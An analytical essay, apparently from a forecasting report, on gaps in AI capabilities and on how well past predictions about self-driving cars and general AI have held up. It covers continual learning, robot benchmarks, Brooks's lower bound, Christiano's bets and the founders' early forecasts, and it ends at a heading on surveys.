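Notes help agents finish long tasks, but they may not make up for experience. An expert on a project can work up to ten times as fast as a skilled newcomer, which gives a rough idea of what experience is worth. METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire, so at a ratio of ten, a model that can do 27 hours of a newcomer's work would do about 2.7 hours of an insider's. That is close to the results of OpenAI's agents in October, which completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that part of the shortfall in real work comes from not knowing the job.

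In January, Hassabis said that a technique for continual learning was missing, and the year's advances in long tasks, proofs and puzzles do not supply it. There has been no visible progress on continual learning that changes a model's weights, although the substitutes for it have improved a great deal.

An employer could measure whether the substitutes are enough. An agent and a new employee would each do 200 similar jobs for the company, with both free to keep notes. The employee would probably keep making fewer mistakes for months. If the agent stopped improving after the first ten or twenty jobs, and a larger model with a longer context stopped at the same point, that would be good evidence that a method is missing.

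### How many examples a model needs

Data efficiency is the hardest of the gaps to judge, because developers publish test scores much more often than the amount of training data behind them. By LeCun's figures, a person would need 400,000 years to read what a typical language model trains on. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency would still leave 4,000 years of reading, and getting down to 20 years would take a 20,000-fold improvement.

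Since May 2024, volunteers in the project that METR used have cut the time needed to train the same small model from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 successive improvements. But they were competing on time, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from needing fewer examples and how much from processing them faster. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have the same weakness because they count operations rather than examples.

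Models now learn a lot from very little *within* a task. Solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle means finding a rule from a few examples. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

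This kind of learning depends on enormous earlier training, much as a programmer's experience helps them pick up a new language quickly. It makes data efficiency matter less in practice when a new task resembles old ones, but it doesn't help much with a rare disease that follows none of the usual patterns. We can't say whether the gap is shrinking for the training itself. Researchers could find out by giving each year's best methods the same 100 million words and as much compute as they can use, then testing what the models have learned. If scores stayed level over several years, that would suggest a limit that better hardware won't overcome.

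### World models and physical skill

The Othello experiment was encouraging about the world models inside language models, but the New York experiment, in which the model's map contained impossible streets, suggests that any test that scores only the answer can miss a faulty world model. A model with a false map can still handle the usual routes, but it could fail when a closed street forces a detour.

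Robot control is a more demanding test, because a wrong prediction about an object usually makes the robot drop it. In the RoboDojo benchmark, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released in September, and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically for robots. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic showed the model controlling physical robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that Anthropic says the model's skill extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

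The testing firm Artificial Analysis found comparable results with a different body. It had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

These scores count against LeCun's view that models of this kind are the wrong base for physical skill, although his own approach has also worked on robot arms, in V-JEPA 2. If predicting tokens left a model with no usable information about how objects behave, a newer version of the same kind of model should not more than double the previous score in two months. LeCun could reply that Anthropic has not disclosed what it trained Fable on, which may include a lot of video or robot data. Such data would weaken the claim that text is enough, but it would not show that the architecture has to change.

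The gap in physical skill is shrinking fast, at least in simulation, but a robot that fails in four episodes out of ten is far from useful in a kitchen. LeCun's ten-year-old who loads a dishwasher on the first attempt is still a good standard. A fair test would use real kitchens that no developer has seen and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the plates. If larger models kept improving in simulation but still failed in real kitchens whenever such a detail changed, LeCun would have good evidence that they lack a concept and not just practice.

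## Whether self-driving is a guide to general AI

Most adults can drive, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person could. Skeptics see this as a warning that general AI could take a long time. Optimists reply that driving is unusual work, and that AI may master many skilled jobs first.

### Brooks's lower bound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the simplest version of the skeptics' argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). An AI with all of a person's abilities could drive a car, so general AI can't arrive before self-driving does. If self-driving is decades away, so is general AI. For the timeline, Brooks relied on Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years".

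If T1, T2 and so on are the dates when AI matches people at each task, then in plain notation:

T(general AI) = max(T1, T2, ..., Tn)

If driving is one of the tasks, then by definition general AI can't come before it. But the formula doesn't put the tasks in order, so AI could master mathematics, programming or law long before driving or long after it. Brooks called driving a very low bound, which suggests that he expected much of the rest to take longer. He corrected a reader who thought he had claimed that self-driving cars need general AI.

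The bound also depends on the definition of general AI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, so a system could qualify without being able to drive. Hassabis's definition also requires physical skill, so his date of 2028 or 2029 for AGI commits him to expecting software that can drive anywhere by then. Similarly, anyone who sees a 50% chance of AI that can do everything by 2030 must see at least a 50% chance of full self-driving by then.

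Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years is the weaker part of the argument. One of Brooks's readers quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then decades of gradual spread. Brooks replied, correctly, that the early services would not be Level 5. But part of those decades is the time it takes to build and sell cars, so software that could drive anywhere might exist for many years before most cars had it.

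### What a teenager learns in ten hours

LeCun uses driving to argue about how AI learns rather than when it will arrive. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while no company has a Level 5 car despite training on vastly more driving. He takes this as evidence that current methods lack something.

Waymo's planning study alone used 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 45,000 times the teenager's ten hours of practice. But a 16-year-old has also been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has spent many of them watching how people and objects move. Counting all those waking hours reduces the ratio to about five. The teenager is also still a beginner after ten hours of practice, and most people wouldn't trust a beginner to drive a taxi.

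In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever suggests that evolution may partly explain LeCun's point. He thinks that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Human learners also have what reinforcement-learning researchers call a *value function*, a running sense of how well things are going. A teenager who takes a corner badly knows it at once, without a teacher, while a model trained with the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets no feedback until it finishes the task.

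But evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge. Erdil (2024) estimates in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while a record of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. People must therefore inherit mostly a good design for learning.

Sutskever also points out that people need far less practice than AI models to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. If so, LeCun is right that something is missing, but mathematics is better evidence for it than driving. Companies don't necessarily need the missing idea to build driverless cars, because they can make up for inefficient learning wherever they can collect enough data.

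### From a good demonstration to a product

When Patel asked Sutskever in 2023 how long AGI would take, Sutskever said he kept his expectations realistic by thinking about self-driving. He said a Tesla seemed able to do everything but clearly had a long way to go in reliability, and he thought language models might be in a similar position.

Karpathy uses self-driving to predict how automation will spread. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he described self-driving as computers taking over labor, which was already happening without any visible jump in economic growth. He expects more general AI to enter society gradually too, doing some things well and failing at others. Patel objected that a driving system does only one job, while a true AGI could take up any job and work out for itself how to fit in, as a skilled immigrant does. Karpathy found no precedent for such a jump, but he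 accepted that software spreads far more easily than anything that touches the physical world.

He also said that self-driving was "not even near done", nearly 40 years after Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. By "done", he means self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driver's license.

Karpathy's own work soon changed much faster than driving had. In the month of the interview, he said AI agents "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but left about 80% to agents in December. He still warned that anyone whose code matters should watch the agents closely.

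METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts rough numbers on this difference. For Tesla, METR started from the average driving time between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving or a person takes over. If that average is k and disengagements come at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is:

P = e^(−t/k)

This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, which gives a 50% time horizon like the one for software tasks. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. At those rates, the driving horizon would grow 8-fold in five years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

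The driving figure is uncertain because it comes from Tesla owners, who may use the system mostly where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it. The trend may also have changed since then. If Tesla is right that version 15 cut critical interventions 25-fold, that one release brought as much improvement as almost eight years of the old trend.

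### Constant attention and second attempts

In 2023, after losing several bets on driverless taxis, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered the best-known reasons for not generalizing from driving. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. A software engineer, by contrast, can think for an hour, write a test and fix whatever fails.

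Retrying can make an unreliable AI system reliable. Suppose an AI writes a correct program half the time, and a test always catches the failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first ten all fail is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. A self-driving car, by contrast, can't attempt the same left turn ten times and keep the best attempt. METR found many tasks that an agent fails every time, so retrying doesn't always help.

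Construction zones show how reliable self-driving cars need to be. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported in May 2026 that Waymo's cars drive through more than 10,000 of them a day. At 99.99% accuracy, the cars would still mishandle about one a day. It would be extraordinary for a programmer's untested code to work that often.

Karpathy thinks software has the same problem, because one mistake in important code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Running many agents at once makes mistakes more frequent. Patel's figure of one human driving mistake every 400,000 miles is about one every 10,000 hours at 40 mph. A company that ran 1,000 coding agents day and night would do 10,000 hours of work in ten hours, so at the same error rate it would have more than two mistakes a day. But the company can review and test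 code before releasing it, so driving is a good guide to software only where those checks miss serious mistakes.

Christiano does think self-driving offers one general lesson, that the gap between fairly good and good enough is much larger than it looks from outside. He expects the same gap throughout machine learning.

### Expensive practice and small computers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, call self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI, noting that people have trained rats and goldfish to drive in a basic way. They attribute much of the slow progress to the difficulty of getting feedback. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, and a simple program could determine the winner of each. Waymo had to send real cars onto real roads, and in their view it had still not reached human-level performance after 14 years.

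They saw the same difficulty in many other important tasks, and gave only a 40% chance that by 2043 researchers would find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do. This is a reasonable worry about work that AI can practice only in the real world. But they also use the delay in driving as evidence that AI still lacks important algorithms. The more the delay is due to the difficulty of getting feedback, the weaker it is as evidence about algorithms. Better simulators also make feedback easier to get. Rowe and colleagues, for example, trained a driving network by having simulated copies of it drive among one another.

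A car's small computer and its need to react quickly also limit the size of its driving model, but most office work has neither limit. Karpathy mostly agreed when Patel raised this, though he expects that serving AI to huge numbers of office workers will require fast, economical models too. The small computers probably explain only part of the delay in self-driving, because Waymo's planning study found that the best driving models are much smaller than the best language models trained with the same compute.

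The performance of self-driving cars on such computers is also a reason for optimism. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. If driving used 1% of that, a car would need at least 10^18, but cars drive themselves with about 10^14. Either the estimate for the brain is much too high, or driving in approved areas is far easier than the full range of driving that humans can do. Erdil's estimate for the whole brain is only 10^14 to 10^16, which would make the performance of today's cars much less surprising.

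### Moravec's paradox

Christiano also argues that driving may be as hard as science or engineering. This applies *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that it is easier to make computers good at things people find hard, such as logic, than at things people find easy, such as seeing and walking. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in 1988 and attributed it to evolution. Our ancestors had about a billion years to develop perception and movement, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Driving feels easy because it relies on the older skills.

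Erdil adds that we judge a skill's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Almost everyone can see and walk well, while a few people are far better than the rest at mathematics, so mathematics seems harder. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress has followed that order so far.

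*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. The essay suggests another reason AI does better at some kinds of reasoning than others, which is that only some provide quick and accurate feedback. For example, a program can score millions of chess games, but there is no comparable way to score millions of legal arguments.

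We can compare the two explanations using results described earlier:

| | Cheap to check | Costly or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent skill | Mathematics and programming: fast progress | Choosing research questions: slow progress |
| Ancient skill | Controlling a simulated robot: fast progress | Driving on public roads: slow progress |

In these four cases, how hard the results are to check predicts the speed of progress better than how old the skill is. Four cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence, but Karpathy's experience also fits this pattern. He spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and then in one night an agent found improvements he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He doubts that such gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

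### Which work resembles driving

Surgery resembles driving in most important ways. A surgeon relies on sight and touch, has to respond quickly to bleeding and can't undo a wrong cut. Night nursing on a hospital ward is similar, because much of the work is routine but a nurse has to notice the one patient who is getting worse. METR describes nursing as one of the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and found that the benchmarks it studied mostly lacked the key skills of nursing.

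Proving theorems and writing software before its release are very different from driving, because mistakes can be fixed before they do harm. A mathematician can put a proof aside for a week and then check every line, and a programmer can rerun the tests after each change. Many jobs combine this kind of work with work in which, as in driving, a mistake can do harm immediately. For example, AI could take over a nurse's paperwork years before anyone trusted it to watch the patients.

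AI doesn't have to master driving before it can do other highly skilled work. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, the same month that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Slow progress in driving is still a reason to expect delays in work like surgery, where mistakes are dangerous and practice is expensive.

Brooks's bound also still holds for any definition of general AI that includes driving, because nobody can say that AI matches people at everything until a car can drive wherever a person could. Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

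Expanding to one prepared city after another would be only modest evidence that driving systems are becoming more general. Sanders has said he would be much more impressed if they could quickly learn to drive in new areas with unfamiliar signs and rules, and so spread rapidly across many countries. People adapt in a similar way when they rent a car abroad.

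## How predictions about self-driving turned out

Most of the dates people have given for self-driving since 2015 were too early, some by almost a decade. A few forecasters did much better. Paul Christiano lost a dozen bets on driverless taxis, then in 2023 gave a new date that was off by only a month or two. Rodney Brooks has been right about most of his dates since 2018, but one was probably eight years too pessimistic.

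### What the companies promised

The deadline for each promise in the table is the latest date its wording allows, so a promise for 2020 was due by December 31, 2020. The miss is the time from that deadline until the promised event happened, or until December 2026 if it still hasn't.

| Who and when | What they promised or hoped for | Due | What happened | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015 | Driverless cars so common that his son won't need a license | End of 2020 | Most people still need one | Almost 6 years so far |
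| Musk, 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Owners still have to supervise | Almost 9 years so far |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Not done by May 2019 | At least 16 months |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis in commercial service | End of 2021 | Ford dropped the plan in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Musk, 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their Teslas | End of 2019 | Owners still have to supervise | Almost 7 years so far |
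| GM, 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities | End of 2019 | Driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 | Over 2 years |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None by that date | Almost 6 years so far |
| Musk, July 2020 | Level 5 | End of 2020 | Not reached | Almost 6 years so far |
| Musk, December 2020 | Full autonomy | End of 2021 | Not reached | Almost 5 years so far |
| Musk, January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Austin | June 2025 | Paying riders still had safety monitors in mid-December | Over 5 months |
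| Musk, July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in owners' cars, in some areas | End of 2025 | Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027 | 11 months so far |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities, making ten | End of 2026 | Ten by early 2026 and 15 by October | Early |
| Waymo | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half a million in November | Due this month |

Urmson's hope and Musk's first promises come from an article in The Ringer that Brooks (2019) quotes. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) records Musk's two promises from 2020. The promise for Austin comes from Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, which Fortune (2025) transcribed.

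GM came closest among the carmakers. Its subsidiary Cruise carried paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, though only late at night and in good weather. GM closed Cruise in December 2024, after almost a decade and $10 billion, according to Brooks (2025). Uber had expected to have 75,000 self-driving cars in 2019 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022, according to a report that Brooks quotes. In December 2020, it gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash.

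*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote staff can help it, so a more generous judge might say some came true late.

Urmson is harder to score because he made several predictions. Nobody can check his 2019 estimate of 30 to 50 years until 2049. He was right to expect small deployments within five years, because Waymo was giving driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by 2024. But he told another interviewer that there would be tens of thousands of these vehicles in that time, and Waymo's whole fleet was still about 4,500 in November 2026.

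Waymo has kept its promises about expanding to new cities. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as planned, and has since tripled the number of cities it serves. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports 14 cities in early September, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports 15 by the end of October.

Waymo will almost certainly miss its target for rides. In February it was giving over 400,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 a week in California alone in September, a record for the state. The national total had passed half a million by November. Weekly rides therefore grew by roughly a quarter in nine months, and at that pace they would take more than two years to double. Waymo can choose to open in a new city, but to double its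 rides it also needs more cars and more customers.

### Tesla's moving date

Musk has usually set deadlines between five months and two years away. In October 2024 he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California "next year", and Brooks counted this as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had predicted the same milestone for the following year.

The date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars has moved at least three times since then. In July 2025 Musk expected it in some areas by the end of that year, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027* (2026). In January 2026 he said that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data. In April he told investors, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). In October Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI,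 gave the second quarter of 2027, which was five to eight months away, compared with about five months for the July 2025 goal.

The promise has also become much smaller. In 2019 Musk described cars that could drive with nobody paying attention, which The Ringer took to mean Level 5. Under the 2027 target, described in UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), owners could add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi network. The cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate, in parts of six metropolitan areas. If Tesla meets this target, it will have a Level 4 service that uses customers' cars, but the 2015 promise will still be unfulfilled.

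A rule from Laplace estimates the chance of success after n failures and no successes as 1/(n + 2). After eleven failures, that is 1 in 13, or about 8%. This is probably too low for Tesla's 2027 target, because the goal is narrower and the company already runs cars with nobody in them in Texas and Florida, but it is a better starting point than Tesla's own date.

Some of the cars Musk made promises about will need new parts to drive themselves. In April 2026 he admitted that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, can't support unsupervised driving. He said it has only an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans to resolve its angriest bunch of owners*. Tesla plans to offer owners a discounted trade-in or a new computer and cameras.

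If Musk is right about the cause, the obstacle for these cars was quantitative, and he underestimated its size. A missed date therefore shows only that the forecaster misjudged how much was left to do, not that a new idea was needed.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%, which at even odds gave him an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar bet. He said he bet to stake out his position, not to make money. He had lowered his estimate to between 50% and 60% by mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018.

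He lost by about two and a half years. The first service that might have met his standard was Waymo's in Phoenix, in 2022, but the company did not reach ten cities until early 2026. He had allowed seven and a half years, and it took about ten. The exact delay depends on whether a service with a waiting list counts, which his readers were arguing about in 2023.

This result is only weak evidence that 60% was a bad estimate. He had a 40% chance of losing if the true chance of winning was 60%, and a 70% chance of losing if it was 30%, so the loss was only 1.75 times as likely under the lower estimate. Losing a dozen bets instead of one adds almost no evidence, because they all depended on the same event.

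In 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he thought he had given too little weight to experts who knew of obstacles that were hard to explain to an outsider. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology was mature enough by 2023 that the exact timing depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

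When a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast, he gave a median of 2.5 years, or about January 2026, for self-driving service in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo's ten cities in early 2026 were Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Orlando is not among the 50 largest, but San Jose is, and Waymo's Bay Area service had reached it in 2025, so the total is still ten and Christiano was off by a month or two. If we count the whole Bay Area as one city, the total reached ten by early September 2026, when Waymo opened in Denver and San Diego, and he was off by at most eight months.

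He also gave a median of 3.5 years for a stricter test, which requires the cars to be able to handle over half of a city's commutes. That median falls in January 2027, and the test will be harder to check because someone has to estimate the share of commutes.

A median forecast is a date with an even chance of being too early or too late, so coming this close took some luck. But by 2023 he could see a working service and how fast it was spreading, while in 2016 he had to guess when one would first appear.

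### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions with dates up to 2050 and promised to score them every year. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists | Held |
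| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 | Held |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten in early 2026 | Held |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | 2027, but by 2031 | No city has plans for one | First date almost certain to hold, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities at the end of October | Likely to hold |
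| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close in San Francisco in 2024 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, whereas Musk's promises fail only if it comes late. Brooks's prediction about the freeway lane therefore counts as correct even if nobody ever builds one. Readers can't tell from either kind of prediction when the forecaster expects the event, unless it includes a second date. Brooks gave a second date for the ban on human drivers, and he now says that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

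The 2032 prediction is the most important one in dispute. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still declined to mark himself wrong, because remote staff sometimes advise the cars and passengers can't choose their exact drop-off point as they can with a human driver.

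Brooks has changed his standard for "driverless" several times. In January 2019 he ruled out cars that a human operates remotely. That May he listed three criteria for an autonomous taxi: no human safety driver, a paying public that chooses the destination, and ordinary streets. Waymo's San Francisco service meets all three. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) described his Cruise rides as "truly driverless", but a year later he said they were not, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

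In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxes the standard to accept services like Waymo's, but only for the prediction about 50 cities. This makes that prediction easier to prove wrong, so he was not simply favoring himself. By the same standard, though, his 2032 prediction would have been about eight years too pessimistic.

A commenter discussing *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the January scorecard posted by calvinfo, accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Brooks believes the cars get human help every few miles. Both could be right, because a person can advise a car without taking over the driving.

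Brooks has a better defense in his original post, where he said his milestones were about viable businesses, not demonstrations. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. By that standard, the 2032 prediction has not yet been proved wrong. But few new transport services make money in their early years, so the result of this test depends more on how long investors will fund losses than on how well the technology works.

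He may also have judged the 50-city prediction too early. In mid-2026 he reasoned that Waymo would end the year with ten cities and would have to quintuple that number in 2027 to reach 50. By the end of October it had 15, three times as many as at the start of the year. Another tripling would bring it to 45 by the end of 2027, just short of 50.

Brooks's newer forecasts about Tesla have been less accurate. In January 2026 he said that its taxis without steering wheels were years away from realistic deployment and might never come. Tesla added these taxis, called Cybercabs, to its Austin fleet about eight months later, though the fleet is still small. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) prematurely described skeptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That had happened to Cruise, but Waymo kept expanding.

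### Why some forecasts did better

Forecasts with exact terms were the easiest to score. When Musk promised a million robotaxis, Brooks proposed counting the Teslas that met his three criteria on December 31, 2020, and predicted zero, a forecast that could be scored without argument. Terms such as "complete autonomy" and "30 to 50 years" leave much more room for argument, and even Brooks's forecasts were hard to score where he had not said how much remote help was too much.

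Stating probabilities also made predictions easier to revise and evaluate. Christiano could lower his estimate from 60% to under 50% as evidence came in, and later work out how wrong he had been. Musk usually gave a date without a probability, so he had no estimate to adjust and each miss looked like a complete failure.

A forecaster's stake in the outcome is useful only if they gain by being right. Christiano lost money when he was wrong, and Brooks has to publish his mistakes every January. An executive can gain from an optimistic forecast long before anyone can check it. Brooks says Musk's predictions pushed up Tesla's share price, and they also helped sell software to customers who are still waiting for it.

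It is unclear whether forecasters did better by expecting the right kind of obstacle. Musk expected more data and better computers to be enough, and his dates were far too early. Brooks expected cities to give driverless cars their own lanes and districts, because he doubted that the cars could cope alone with ordinary traffic. His dates mostly held, but cities built none of this, and Waymo's cars drive among human drivers without it. Christiano had no detailed theory of the obstacle in 2016. He reasoned only that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from current limitations.

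These records also make forecasters look more optimistic than they were. Suppose 100 people worked on self-driving in 2016. Ninety of them expected it to take more than ten years but said nothing in public, and the other ten announced that it would arrive in 2020. A list of public predictions would include only the ten wrong ones, even though most people in the field were right.

Christiano's experience suggests that something like this happened. Most of the experts and technology workers he talked to in 2016 thought ten cities by 2023 was unlikely, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought giving it even odds was crazy. He attributes the field's reputation for wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. His sample was small and he was recalling their views seven years later, but those people had been willing to bet against him, and they won.

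## How predictions about general AI turned out

Forecasters have been wrong about general AI in both directions. The field's founders expected machines to match people within about twenty years, which was decades too early. More recently, researchers have often expected too little. In 2023 they predicted that AI would not solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis until about 2050, but Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in 2026.

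### The founders' deadlines

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusted its connections with experience. The New York Times, quoted in Transformer, called it the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself "and be conscious of its existence", but gave no date. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules instead, though neural networks can now talk, see and write.

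Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, did set a deadline. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given at a banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion.
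- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics valued.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

A computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost 30 years after the deadline. AI had certainly proved important new theorems by November 2026, so that prediction came true at most 59 years late. The other two predictions are hard to judge, because critics disagree about music, and almost any theory in psychology consists of qualitative statements.

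In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts to read them in context, points out that Simon still expected people to have jobs. He expected their advantage to remain greatest in face-to-face service and in work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. His date was wrong by at least 46 years, but he was closer on the order in which machines would gain abilities, since AI now proves famous theorems but can't yet drive everywhere a person can.

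Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. According to a 1970 article in Life magazine, he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. People often cite this as the worst forecast of the period, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains at least one error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". By 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, expected progress to take anywhere from five to 500 years. He said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins" and about a third of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. In other words, he thought progress depended mainly on new ideas.

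Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. Only the 42% who thought it would take longer have been right so far.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 dated predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'.

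The comparison with amateurs turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. The column that Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not who that person was. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Both authors accept the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

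| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The table shows that some groups were more optimistic than others, but nobody can yet say which was most accurate because most of the predicted dates are still ahead. The optimism of AGI researchers may come from selection, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people do in surveys. Lists of public promises about self-driving probably have the same bias toward early dates.

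Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", much like the distinction between quantitative and qualitative bottlenecks. They think people can predict grind fairly well but can hardly predict insight at all. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They guessed from the problem's age that a proof was probably not close, and it came 14 years later.

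### What researchers said in surveys

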